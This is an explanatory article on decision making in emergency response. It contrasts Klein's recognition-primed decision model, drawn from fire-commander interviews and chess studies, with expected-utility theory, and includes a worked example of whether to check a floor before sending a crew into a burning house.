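# Naturalistic versus normative and prescriptive decision making in emergency response

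## What do naturalistic, normative and prescriptive mean?

Naturalistic decision making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Fire commanders were among its first subjects. Decision theory, an older field rooted in mathematics and economics, is mainly concerned with what makes a choice rational. Emergency services draw on both. They rely on experienced officers, who often act on the first workable idea that comes to them, but they also teach those officers to assess, then plan, then act. When experience, procedure and theory conflict, it is not obvious which to follow. The answer depends partly on the purpose of each, which researchers distinguish with the terms "descriptive", "normative" and "prescriptive".

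A fire described by Orasanu and Connolly in the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) makes the difference easier to see. A crew arrives at a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke or flames at the front, so he walks round to the side. Through a basement window he sees that the laundry chute is burning and that the fire has reached the basement ceiling. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above with hoses, but they report that it has already passed the second floor. When he returns to the front, he sees smoke pouring from the eaves and concludes that the fire has climbed the chute to the fourth floor and spread along the corridor from back to front. He calls for a second unit and tells his crew to stop fighting the fire and search room by room. They get everyone out. The second unit arrives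 within ten minutes, but the fire guts the building.

The officer in this story is the incident commander, the person in charge at the scene. *Incident Commander Responsibilities*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists the commander's duties, which are to set priorities and objectives, develop strategy and tactics, order and release resources, approve the plan and ensure safety. In Britain, according to *Command roles and responsibilities* from the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), commanders can delegate tasks but stay accountable for health and safety. A more senior officer who arrives later can advise instead of taking over, since continuity may matter more. Countries also divide command differently. In Norway a police officer has overall command, while an ambulance commander and a physician jointly direct the medical effort, according to *A retrospective observational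 study of medical incident command and decision-making*, a study of the 2011 Oslo bombing.

Orasanu and Connolly pointed out that most decision research would treat the fire as a "decision event", in which one person surveys a fixed list of options, weighs the consequences of each and picks the best. In this view, the commander could send firefighters to the basement or the roof, search for residents, call more companies, wet down the roof or protect the neighbouring buildings. He would rate each action on saving lives, preserving the building, protecting his crew, conserving resources and containing the fire, then weight the ratings by the importance of each aim and combine them into a score. Suppose only two aims count, with a weight of 10 for lives and 3 for the building. A search rated 9 out of 10 for lives and 1 for the building scores 10 × 9 + 3 × 1 = 93. Using hoses from above, rated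 4 for lives and 8 for the building, scores 64, so he orders the search.

The arithmetic is easy, but the ratings depend on what the commander believes about the fire. When he first saw the burning chute, he thought the fire was still low in the building, so hosing it from above was a sensible way to protect everybody. A rating of 4 makes sense only after the crew's report and the smoke at the eaves. The story can therefore also be read as a stream of assessment and action, in which most of the effort goes into finding out what kind of fire this is. The crew carrying out the first order fight the fire and report back on it. Once the commander understands the fire differently, the search is the obvious thing to do, and his priority moves from the building to the people. Orasanu and Connolly preferred this reading because it fits what fire commanders had told the psychologist Gary Klein. The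 commanders said they recognise a type of situation, think of one plausible action and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work.

Their rewriting of the fire as a single choice is a little unfair to decision theory, because a theorist can treat the whole sequence as one choice among strategies, each specifying what to do after every possible report from the crew. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) take this approach in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, but they call its assumption that a person can coherently rank all such possibilities "mind boggling". Nobody ranks them all outside a burning building. Whether that counts against the theory depends on what the theory is meant to do.

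### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive

Older writing on decisions usually used two categories, how people choose and how they ought to choose. Bell and colleagues added a third, how to help real people choose, and proposed a separate test for each.

A descriptive account describes how people actually decide, and it is judged by whether it matches the choices researchers observe. "Fire commanders usually go straight from sizing up the situation to acting" is a descriptive claim. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) tested it in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* by fitting British commanders with head-mounted cameras at 33 incidents, and their results supported it.

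A normative theory specifies what makes a choice rational, whether or not anyone can follow it. It is judged by whether its principles are acceptable as an ideal, not by how many people follow them. One such principle is that a commander should send a crew into a burning house only if doing so has a higher expected utility than keeping them outside. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.

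A prescriptive approach offers methods and advice to help real people, with their limits, decide better. It is judged by whether the people who use it make better decisions. For example, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey taught commanders a rapid mental check, the "decision controls", to use once an action has come to mind. Commanders ask themselves what the action is for, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefits are worth the risks.

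Normative, descriptive and prescriptive researchers can treat the same fact differently. Most normative theories require preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A commander who would rather search than ventilate, rather ventilate than attack the fire, and rather attack the fire than search violates this requirement. A normative theorist will call these preferences incoherent, or perhaps question whether the requirement is too strict. A descriptive researcher will try to explain them, for instance by supposing that each comparison draws attention to a different aspect of the fire. A prescriptive researcher has to help the commander resolve the circular preferences while there is still time to act.

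Bell and colleagues took an example from a study in which McNeil and others asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have the first, 10 die during treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Nobody dies during the second, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as deaths, 61% chose the second treatment, compared with 37% when they gave the same figures as survivors. That is a descriptive finding, and most normative theories do not allow for this difference, because the information is identical. The prescriptive problem is what a doctor should tell a patient. When McNeil and colleagues gave both versions together, the answers were close to those of the people who had seen only the deaths. Most people who learned that their answers were inconsistent wanted to change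 one of them, but could not tell which.

Prescriptive advice has to fit the person who receives it, so it is more than normative theory in simpler language. Bell and colleagues accepted that the best advice for some people is to carry on as they are, because a new method of analysis might get in the way of what they already do well. They also said that a prescriber might recommend satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, if working out the best one would be hopelessly complicated. So in emergency command, a person can accept expected utility as the standard of rational choice and still advise an experienced fire officer not to calculate it.

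In the second chapter of the 1993 book, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz used "prescriptive" differently. By the "prescriptive role" of decision theory, they meant the assumption that the only rational way for anyone to decide is the way an ideal, all-knowing chooser would. They were rejecting the use of a normative theory as a standard for real people, which Bell and colleagues would not have called a prescriptive role. There is therefore less disagreement between the two texts than their vocabulary suggests.

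### What makes a setting naturalistic

Unlike "normative" and "prescriptive", "naturalistic" refers to where and on whom researchers do their work. Orasanu and Connolly listed eight features that are common in real decisions and rare in the laboratory. They said that the list is not a strict definition and that few settings have all eight at their worst. The apartment fire comes close to that extreme.

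| Feature | The apartment fire |
|---|---|
| Ill-structured problem | The commander arrives knowing almost nothing, and no one hands him a list of options |
| Uncertain, dynamic environment | The front of the building looks harmless, and soon afterwards smoke is pouring from the eaves |
| Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals | Saving lives displaces saving the building, and the crew's own safety competes with both |
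| Action and feedback loops | The crew goes in to fight the fire and reports how far it has spread |
| Time stress | The commander has minutes at most |
| High stakes | Residents and firefighters may die |
| Multiple players | The commander depends on his crew's reports and on a second unit |
| Organisational goals and norms | The story is silent here, but a fire service supplies its own priorities and standard operating procedures (written rules for handling a type of incident) |

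The first six features are strong in this fire and the last two are weaker, because one officer commands a single crew, whereas in a disaster police, fire and ambulance commanders must agree on a plan. Other fire-service work has fewer of the features. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues described a road collision in which a car had rolled several times and hit a lamppost. The driver was stuck inside but had escaped serious injury, so although the risk was high, the crew could take the time to make as much space as possible and bring him out on a board. General claims about "emergency decisions" therefore need care, because a method that is useless in the apartment fire might work well at the roadside.

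The eight difficulties do not include experience, because it belongs to the person and not to the setting. Orasanu and Connolly discussed it separately, and the book's editors counted "knowledgeable people" among the key features of NDM. A recruit put in charge of the apartment fire would face all eight difficulties, but NDM research is mainly about experienced decision makers, such as an officer who has seen laundry-chute fires before.

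### How the naturalistic movement began

The idea that experts recognise good moves came from chess. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed this to perceptual skill. They estimated that a master learns 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces over about a decade of serious play, and argued that recognising a familiar pattern lets a player think of a good move without calculating all the alternatives.

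Meanwhile, most decision researchers were running experiments with students on problems that had a known best answer. Klein argued in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008) that by the late 1980s this work had made it fairly clear that people did not list options, estimate probabilities and utilities, and build decision trees, but had shown much less about what they did instead. The training and decision aids based on the formal theories also failed to improve decisions or to catch on in the field. Klein is a founder of the rival approach and so not a neutral source, but armed forces had their own reasons to be interested in a different kind of research. In 1985 Orasanu established a US Army Research Institute programme to make decision research more useful to practitioners. It funded several of the people who would become the movement's core and brought them together at regular reviews, as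 Klein and Wright recall in *Macrocognition* (2016).

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with one of the navy's most advanced air-defence systems, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread their computer data and believed it was descending at fighter speed, perhaps to attack. The naval inquiry concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the same newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The US Navy later started its own research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress.

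Kahneman and Klein credit the shootdown with crystallising the movement. Its role was probably more modest, because the Army's programme was already three years old. The Vincennes incident added urgency and drew the Navy's attention. Although NDM has a reputation for admiring experts, it came about partly because trained people misread a situation.

The Army institute sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, from 25 to 27 September 1989, and Klein's company organised it. More than 30 researchers in military tactics, medicine, weather forecasting, nuclear plant control and executive planning attended, and they coined the term "naturalistic decision making". The chapters they discussed became the 1993 book. Lipshitz's chapter reviewed nine models that members of the group had developed largely independently. Klein took it as a good sign that the models reached similar conclusions, namely that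 experienced people use what they know to classify a situation quickly, and that the classification suggests what to do. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because the organisers had invited researchers who already studied decisions in the field. The movement has since spread beyond its military beginnings, and *Naturalistic decision making (NDM)* (Gore, Shortland and colleagues, 2023) lists health care, the emergency services, sport, intelligence and financial trading among its subjects.

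### Two meanings of "normative"

Research on the fire service uses the word "normative" differently from decision theory. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues use it for a stage model, a taught sequence of situation assessment, plan formulation and plan execution. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1933 that people solve problems in orderly phases, and they found the same three steps in the command system that UK fire services used. The commander first gathers information about the incident, the resources and the hazards, then sets objectives, considers possible solutions and settles on a tactical plan, and finally gives the orders and checks that crews carry them out.

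The stage model describes the order of the steps and contains no probabilities or values, while expected-utility theory is about which option to prefer and does not specify the steps. Bell and colleagues mention a theorem that anyone whose comparisons between actions are consistent, in a precise sense, must behave *as if* they had probabilities and utilities and had calculated with them, though they need not actually calculate anything. A commander could therefore work through assessment, planning and execution in order and still carry out a terrible plan. Another could glance at the smoke and immediately take the action that a full calculation would have favoured, which would satisfy the theory but break the stage model.

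So when a fire-service researcher reports that commanders depart from normative models, the finding is that they skip the planning step, which does not imply that they choose irrationally. Experiments from Maurice Allais in 1953 to Kahneman and Tversky have found choices that violate expected utility, but none of them shows that assessing, planning and acting in order is a bad way to manage a fire. The two kinds of normative model overlap in one respect, because planning as fire services teach it and a decision analyst's method both include thinking of possible solutions and choosing among them. Evidence that commanders seldom compare options therefore counts against both as descriptions of what happens at fires, but it leaves open whether comparing options would have led to better choices.

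In Bell and colleagues' terms the stage model is prescriptive, so it should be judged by whether commanders who learn it do better. The NFCC's current guidance, *Decision-making*, treats it roughly this way. The guidance acknowledges that commanders at real incidents do not always decide linearly, and sets out a process of situation, plan, decision controls and action in which an officer may go directly from situation to action. The officer should still run through the controls before acting where feasible, or as soon as possible afterwards. Here a descriptive finding has changed a prescription without requiring any revision to the theory of rational choice.

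## How does an experienced commander choose without comparing options?

An officer who goes directly from situation to action, as the NFCC guidance allows, skips the step in which a planner would think up alternatives, but still needs an action good enough to risk a crew on. The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model is Klein's explanation of how officers find one. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, built it from interviews they held in 1985 with experienced American fire officers. They had guessed that commanders under time pressure would compare two options instead of a full list, which they thought was a radical idea, but the officers mostly described thinking of only one.

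### The model as a procedure

1. The commander looks at the scene and recognises a familiar type of situation, such as a fire climbing a vertical shaft.
2. Recognition brings four things with it: goals that make sense here, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.
3. If the match is close, or there is no time, the commander carries out the action. If something about the scene is unusual and there is time, the commander first imagines carrying it out, which is called mental simulation.
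4. The commander adopts an action that works in the imagination and modifies one that has a fixable problem. If the problem has no fix, the commander drops the action and moves on to the next most typical one.
5. Throughout, the commander compares events with the expectations. If they differ, the commander has probably misread the situation and needs to reassess it.

The apartment fire from the previous section shows how the four products of recognition work. In Klein and colleagues' 1993 book, Klein explained that the commander's goal was at first to put the fire out, because he thought it had only just started. The important cue was how far the fire had climbed up the laundry chute. The commander expected his crews to get above it in time, and the typical action was to send hoses upstairs. When the crews' report and the smoke at the eaves showed that he was wrong, all four products changed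 together. The goal became rescue, and the front stairway, which had not mattered before, now mattered as the main way out. He expected that the fire might spread too fast for everyone to escape, and the typical action became a search.

A commander who considers one action at a time always has something ready to do, while one who scores a list of options has no answer until the scoring is finished. However, a commander who accepts the first workable action does not find out whether another would have been better.

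### Three variants

Later writers usually divide the model into three variants. *Naturalistic Decision-Making in Sport* (Bossard, Kérivel and colleagues, 2022) lists them as a simple match, diagnosis of the situation, and evaluation of a course of action.

In a simple match, the commander recognises the situation and acts. One officer in the 1985 interviews began to walk round a burning factory, saw fire coming through a wall, and immediately ordered his crew to turn their hoses on it. He could have finished his inspection first, but he recognised a good place to attack the fire and did not want it to spread while he walked.

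Commanders need to diagnose a situation when they cannot tell what kind it is. At a plastics factory, an officer saw smoke at the front, took it for a simple fire and aimed his hoses at the source. Water that reaches the seat of a fire should turn the smoke whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. The smoke did not change, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. Then the crew he had sent to the roof reported that part of it felt spongy. All roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, so he went up to check, agreed, and ordered everyone off. He now believed that a much larger fire was burning directly below. He spent nearly all of his effort working out what he was dealing with, and each new diagnosis made the next order obvious.

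People can also diagnose a situation by trying to build a story that explains it. Klein applied the model to an Israeli general who had to decide in 1973 whether a Libyan airliner was lost or hostile. The aircraft had appeared to be landing and then fled west. The general tried and failed to imagine an innocent pilot doing this, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate, and forcing it down became the obvious course. It was a lost civilian flight, and most of the people on board died. Klein wrote that it is hard to specify a better strategy even in retrospect. This seems too generous, because failing to think of an innocent explanation is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the explanation depends on what a confused crew believes.

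In the third variant, evaluation of a course of action, the commander understands the situation well enough but doubts that the typical action will work. One rescue commander, called to a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside, noticed that the roof supports had broken. The standard procedure was to use the "jaws of life", a hydraulic tool that prises metal apart, and firefighters were shouting for it. He realised that he could push the roof off and lift the driver out instead. He spent a few seconds imagining how his crew would move the driver, at what angle, and where they would support the back. He went through it at least once more and found no problem, so he gave the order. The rescue succeeded.

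Bossard and colleagues report a review of expert decisions in sport in which 60–81% were classed as simple matches, 13–28% as diagnosis and about 3–24% as evaluation. Handball goalkeepers and football defenders did more diagnosis and simulation when they were far from the ball and had more time. A commander whose fire is stable probably does more of both too.

### The hot, quiet house

Klein and colleagues' best example of a failed expectation is a fire that had happened ten years before they heard about it. A captain, who was not in overall command, led a crew into the ground floor of a house that was giving off smoke but showing no flames. In a back room they saw flames shooting up from time to time and aimed a hose at them, but the flames kept returning. The room was also unusually hot and quiet, which the captain noticed partly because he wore the ear flaps of his mask open. He ordered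 his men out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement, which he had not suspected.

He put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues argued that his cue was the mismatch between what he expected and what he observed. The captain had taken it for an ordinary house fire with its seat in the back room. If so, hitting the flames with water should have cooled the room, and a fire that hot should have been loud. A fire below the floor explains both surprises, but he did not think of one, and said that he had no idea what was going on. In terms of the procedure above, he discovered that he had misread the situation and left before he had found a better reading.

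His own words support this explanation better than they support a sixth sense, because he could name both what he expected and what he noticed instead. He said, "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't," and added that the quietness "got me".

The report's two versions of the story differ slightly, so the exact timing deserves little weight. In the short one, the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew getting out. In the longer one, the captain was still inside, looking for a man his crew had called out was missing. He had sent the man outside for a break himself. He jumped from a window as the floor of the next room fell in. Knowing about the basement may also have made him remember the warning signs more clearly, and an officer whose bad feeling about a house came to nothing is unlikely to choose that house for an interview. The case is good evidence that a hunch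 can have ordinary causes, but it doesn't show how often hunches are right.

### How RPD differs from its neighbours

Satisficing is the idea closest to RPD. Klein accepted that commanders satisfice, but satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching. It does not explain how anyone thinks of a workable option without first listing the others. A recruit who satisficed might reject five bad ideas before reaching a tolerable one, while the fire spread. RPD adds that options come from recognition, with the most typical first. It also differs in how options are tested. A satisficer could compare an option with minimum standards for safety, speed, and so on. Klein and colleagues considered a model like this and decided that it was more systematic than what the officers described, which was imagining the action and looking for problems.

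One rescue in the study shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first considered the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and the crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then looked for another way to use it but found nothing simple enough to talk his crew through. In less than a minute, he had settled on the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with one buckle. But the belt is made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender. She slipped through it and fell into the arms of a ladder crew below. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and more secure,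 but the commander didn't think of it until afterwards because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool.

RPD also differs from reasoning by analogy with a particular past event. The researchers expected to find a lot of this but found very little. When officers did remember a specific incident, it drew their attention to one hazard and did not supply a plan for the whole fire. One commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. The officers had seen so many house fires that the individual cases had merged into a general idea of how such fires go, which Klein and colleagues called a prototype. The researchers thought less experienced officers would probably still rely on particular cases.

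Recognition also differs from following simple rules that anyone could apply. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, reports that the first fire chief he interviewed said he made no decisions and just followed protocol. Asked to show it, the chief admitted, "It's not written down." Such a protocol is hard to write down because it takes experience to judge the condition in each rule. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is excellent advice for someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. Even "hit the seat of the fire" takes judgement. In one house fire, the quickest way to do this might have been through the back windows, but that would have driven the fire further into the house, so the commander sent the hose in through the front. He said that attacking from the back might be right if the house was empty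 or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the neighbours. Klein and colleagues admitted that a rule with enough of these conditions attached is hard to tell apart from a prototype. A detailed procedure used by an experienced officer may therefore work in much the same way as recognition.

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model involves more than gut feeling. Recognition is quick, and officers often cannot explain it, but mental simulation is conscious and deliberate. The commander at the crashed car, for example, held back for several seconds to think while his crew shouted for the cutters. Klein used the word "primed" because recognition suggests the decision without determining it. Only the simple match resembles an unaided hunch, and even then the commander can discover that the hunch is wrong if events contradict his expectations.

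### Is the first option any good?

A commander who starts with one option depends on that option being good. On his web page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, Gary Klein writes that the model's "most critical assertion" is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. Interviews about fires cannot test this properly because nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out, so researchers have used games, in which experts can grade each option.

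Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that strong players tend to think of their better moves first. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, tested a similar idea with handball players, who looked at attacking situations, imagined they had the ball, and said what they could do next. The players stopped after three or four options and chose their first more than 60% of the time. Those who came up with fewer options made better decisions and chose their first idea more often.

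*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy and colleagues, 2022) describes a more detailed test of 34 chess players, most of them competitors at a European university championship. The players were grouped by Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into ten masters, 14 experts and ten "advanced" players. For each of four positions, they had 15 seconds to write down the best move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, graded the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

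The masters' first moves were significantly better than their second and third, as Klein's model implies, while the weaker players' first moves were no better than their later ones. The weaker players made better choices after the four minutes, but the extra time did not improve the masters' choices. The masters also listed slightly more moves than the others, although the researchers had predicted fewer. That difference was not significant, but it suggests that skill improves the first idea more than it shortens the list. The samples were small, and the evidence that time helps masters less than others fell just short of statistical significance.

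Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with the same four positions on 92 players, most of them weaker. The players listed 2.2 moves on average and kept their first move only 37.3% of the time. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Together with the masters' results, this supports Klein's claim about experts, but it also shows how much expertise the claim may require. Many of these players were serious tournament competitors, so it would be rash to assume that a few years as a fire officer are enough to make someone's first idea reliable.

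Chess is also easier in one respect, because both players can see the whole board. A fire commander has to work out what is happening, and in the hot, quiet house the mistake was made at that step. The experiments on first moves are therefore more relevant to how commanders choose a typical action once they have assessed the situation than to how they assess it.

### What the model leaves open

Klein and colleagues presented the model in 1988 as a source of hypotheses and listed several parts that needed more research. One was whether people store typical actions in a fixed order, as the commander in the overpass rescue seemed to when moving straight from the harness to the strap. Another was how prototypes work. The model has no rule for how closely a scene must resemble a prototype before the commander should act without simulating, or for how large a surprise should count as a failed expectation.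 The captain in the house hit the flames twice before he gave up on his first reading, and the model can't be used to judge whether he should have left after the first attempt.

The officers may also have compared options without being aware of it. Klein replied in 1993 that nobody can prove that something is not happening, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe in a hidden comparison. That is a fair defence of the simpler explanation, but interviews alone cannot rule out a hidden comparison, because both explanations predict that the officer will remember a single option.

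The least settled question is when to stop simulating. A commander could imagine an action once, three times or not at all, and could include the wind, the crew's fatigue or the thickness of a casualty's clothes. In Klein's account, people simulate if they have time and stop when the action seems to work. With a few more seconds on the overpass, the commander might have pictured the belt slipping, but the woman might also have fallen before anyone secured her. Deciding whether to take those seconds means weighing the chance of finding a flaw against the danger of delay, and the RPD model has no method for doing that.

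## What would decision theory have the same commander do?

Decision theory has a method for the problem that the RPD model leaves open, which is whether a few more seconds of thought are worth the delay. A theorist treats waiting as one more option, works out its expected utility and compares it with that of acting now. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the formula is, in slightly simplified notation:

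EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

A is an act, such as sending a crew into a house, and o is a possible result. P(o | A) is the probability of that result if the commander chooses the act, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good the result is. Σ means adding up the products for all possible results. A rational commander chooses the act with the highest total.

Utilities need not be selfish, so a commander's utilities can consist entirely of other people's lives. But they have to measure how much better one result is than another, not just rank the results. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the three values are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker ranks the results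 in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, 4.4 to 4. Likewise, a commander who knows only that a clean rescue is better than a lost house, and a lost house better than a dead firefighter, cannot use the formula yet.

Theorists usually treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, because most decisions don't come with known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the case of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics but must still judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. A fire officer with statistics on floor collapses would likewise have to judge whether they apply to the house in front of him.

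### What the axioms require

Why should anyone maximise this particular quantity? The main argument is the theorem, mentioned earlier, that consistent choosers behave as if they were doing so already. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a version of it in 1944 and defined consistency by four axioms. In plain words, they are:

- Completeness: given any two options, the commander prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
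- Transitivity: his preferences do not run in a circle, as those of the commander in the first section did.
- Continuity: if he ranks three results as good, middling and terrible, some gamble between the good one and the terrible one is exactly as attractive to him as the middling one for certain.
- Independence: if he likes B at least as much as A, he still does when both become prizes in otherwise identical gambles.

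In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to choices in which nobody supplies the probabilities. If a person's preferences satisfy his longer list of axioms, we can infer both probabilities and utilities from those preferences.

The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Someone with circular preferences will accept any swap for something they like at least as much, and will pay a little for something they strictly prefer, so they can end up with what they started with and less money. At a fire, a commander with circular preferences would lose time. If his crew is ventilating, he will switch them to searching, then to attacking, then back to ventilating, because each change looks like an improvement, and the fire will grow while he does this.

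Continuity is harder to accept. It implies that, to save property, a commander should take some risk of a firefighter's death if the risk is small enough. Many people reject such trades in the abstract, but the encyclopedia argues that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and so take a tiny risk of death for a small gain. A fire service makes a similar trade whenever it drives an engine through traffic to a burning shed.

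Independence is the axiom people violate most often, and the best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400 when the rest pay nothing. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 in the first choice to prefer the 34 tickets in the second. Some theorists have weakened the axiom so that these people don't count as irrational, and whether expected utility is the right standard remains in dispute.

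All four axioms restrict which preferences can go together, so an officer can satisfy them without calculating anything. The encyclopedia calls the theory a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside whether a person's beliefs are reasonable. An officer who is sure, for no good reason, that a burning floor will hold could send a crew onto it without breaking any axiom. The formula gives a commander useful advice only if the probabilities roughly reflect the actual fire.

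### A crew at the door

Suppose a house is on fire and a neighbour thinks someone may still be inside. The commander can send a crew in or attack the fire from outside. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the method works.

The chance that someone is trapped is 0.5. If someone is, a crew that enters has a 0.6 probability of saving them, and an attack from outside has a 0.1 probability. Entering leads to an expected 0.02 firefighter deaths if the floor is sound and 0.4 if it is weak. An outside attack puts no firefighter at risk. The commander counts every life equally and ignores property and injuries, so an option's score is the expected number of people saved minus the expected number of firefighters killed.

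| | Sound floor | Weak floor |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.28 | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.10 |
| Attack from outside | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

The commander should send the crew in if the floor is sound and keep them out if it is weak, because in a hundred fires with weak floors, entry would save 30 residents and kill 40 firefighters. The hard part is finding out the state of the floor. Once he knows it, the choice is clear, much as it was for the commanders Klein interviewed once they recognised the type of fire.

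The other numbers matter less. On a sound floor, entry is the better choice if the chance that someone is trapped is above 0.04. On a weak floor, it is better only if that chance is above 0.8. A commander who knows the state of the floor can therefore choose without knowing whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.7. Bell and colleagues recommend this kind of break-even analysis because people's estimates are often vague. If a decision maker is unsure whether a value is 10, 15 or 20, but the choice would change only at 40, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

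The same test works for the values. Counting every life equally is an ethical assumption, and some services might give more weight to the lives of their own crews. In the example, a commander could count a firefighter's death as anything from 0.63 to 12.5 times as bad as a resident's and still enter if the floor is sound and stay out if it is weak. So people who weigh these lives differently could often agree on the decision.

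In a 1980 paper, Ronald Howard of Stanford University argued that a person can rationally put a price on a small risk to his own life, but that only he or an agent he has chosen may ethically use the method to make decisions about his life. By that standard, a commander needs the crew's consent before weighing risks to their lives this way. Firefighters accept some danger when they join, but they probably do not accept every risk that a calculation favours.

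### What is a minute worth?

Usually the commander does not know what state the floor is in. Let q be the probability that it is weak. Entering at once then scores

0.28 × (1 − q) − 0.10 × q = 0.28 − 0.38q

This is higher than the 0.05 for an outside attack as long as q is below about 0.61. If these were the only two options, a commander who thought the floor more likely sound than weak should send the crew in.

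Now suppose that a firefighter can find out in one minute whether the floor is weak. The delay cuts the chance of saving a trapped person by entry from 0.6 to 0.5. If the floor proves sound, the crew enters and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.23. If it proves weak, they attack from outside and the score is 0.05, on the assumption that the minute makes no difference to the outside attack. Checking first therefore scores

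0.23 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.23 − 0.18q

| Probability that the floor is weak | Enter at once | Check first | Attack from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.158 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.104 | 0.05 |

The commander should check the floor only if he thinks the chance that it is weak, q, is more than 0.25. When the floor is weak, checking raises the score from −0.10 to 0.05, a gain of 0.15. When the floor is sound, checking lowers the score by 0.05 because the crew goes in a minute later. The gain is three times the loss, so the threshold is one chance in four. If the fire were spreading faster and the minute's delay cut the chance of rescue to 0.3, he should check only if q were more than 0.5.

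Theorists call this gain the value of information, and it is zero if the answer could not change the commander's decision. If he can hear someone shouting and puts the chance that a person is trapped at 0.9, he should send the crew in even on a weak floor, so a minute spent checking the floor is wasted. With a chance of 0.7, the check is worth making only if q is above about 0.58, and with a chance of 0.3, only if it is above about 0.11. A vague estimate of the chance that someone is trapped therefore matters a good deal when he is deciding whether to check the floor, although it did not matter when he knew the floor's state.

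Real checks, unlike the one in the example, are sometimes wrong. If the check misses half of all weak floors, some crews will enter a minute late and still fall through. Checking is then worthwhile only if q is between 0.5 and about 0.64. Above that range, the commander should attack from outside without checking.

Howard worked through a lower-stakes case in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Joe is considering a used car priced $100 below the going rate. He learns that one in five cars of this model is a "lemon" that will need $200 of repairs, while the others will need only $40. If he buys, he has a 0.8 probability of gaining $60 and a 0.2 probability of losing $100, for an expected gain of $28. A stranger who can identify lemons from the serial number offers to tell him whether this car is one. With that knowledge, Joe would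 buy only a good car, and his expected gain would be 0.8 × $60 = $48. The information is therefore worth $20, and he should refuse to pay the $25 the stranger asks.

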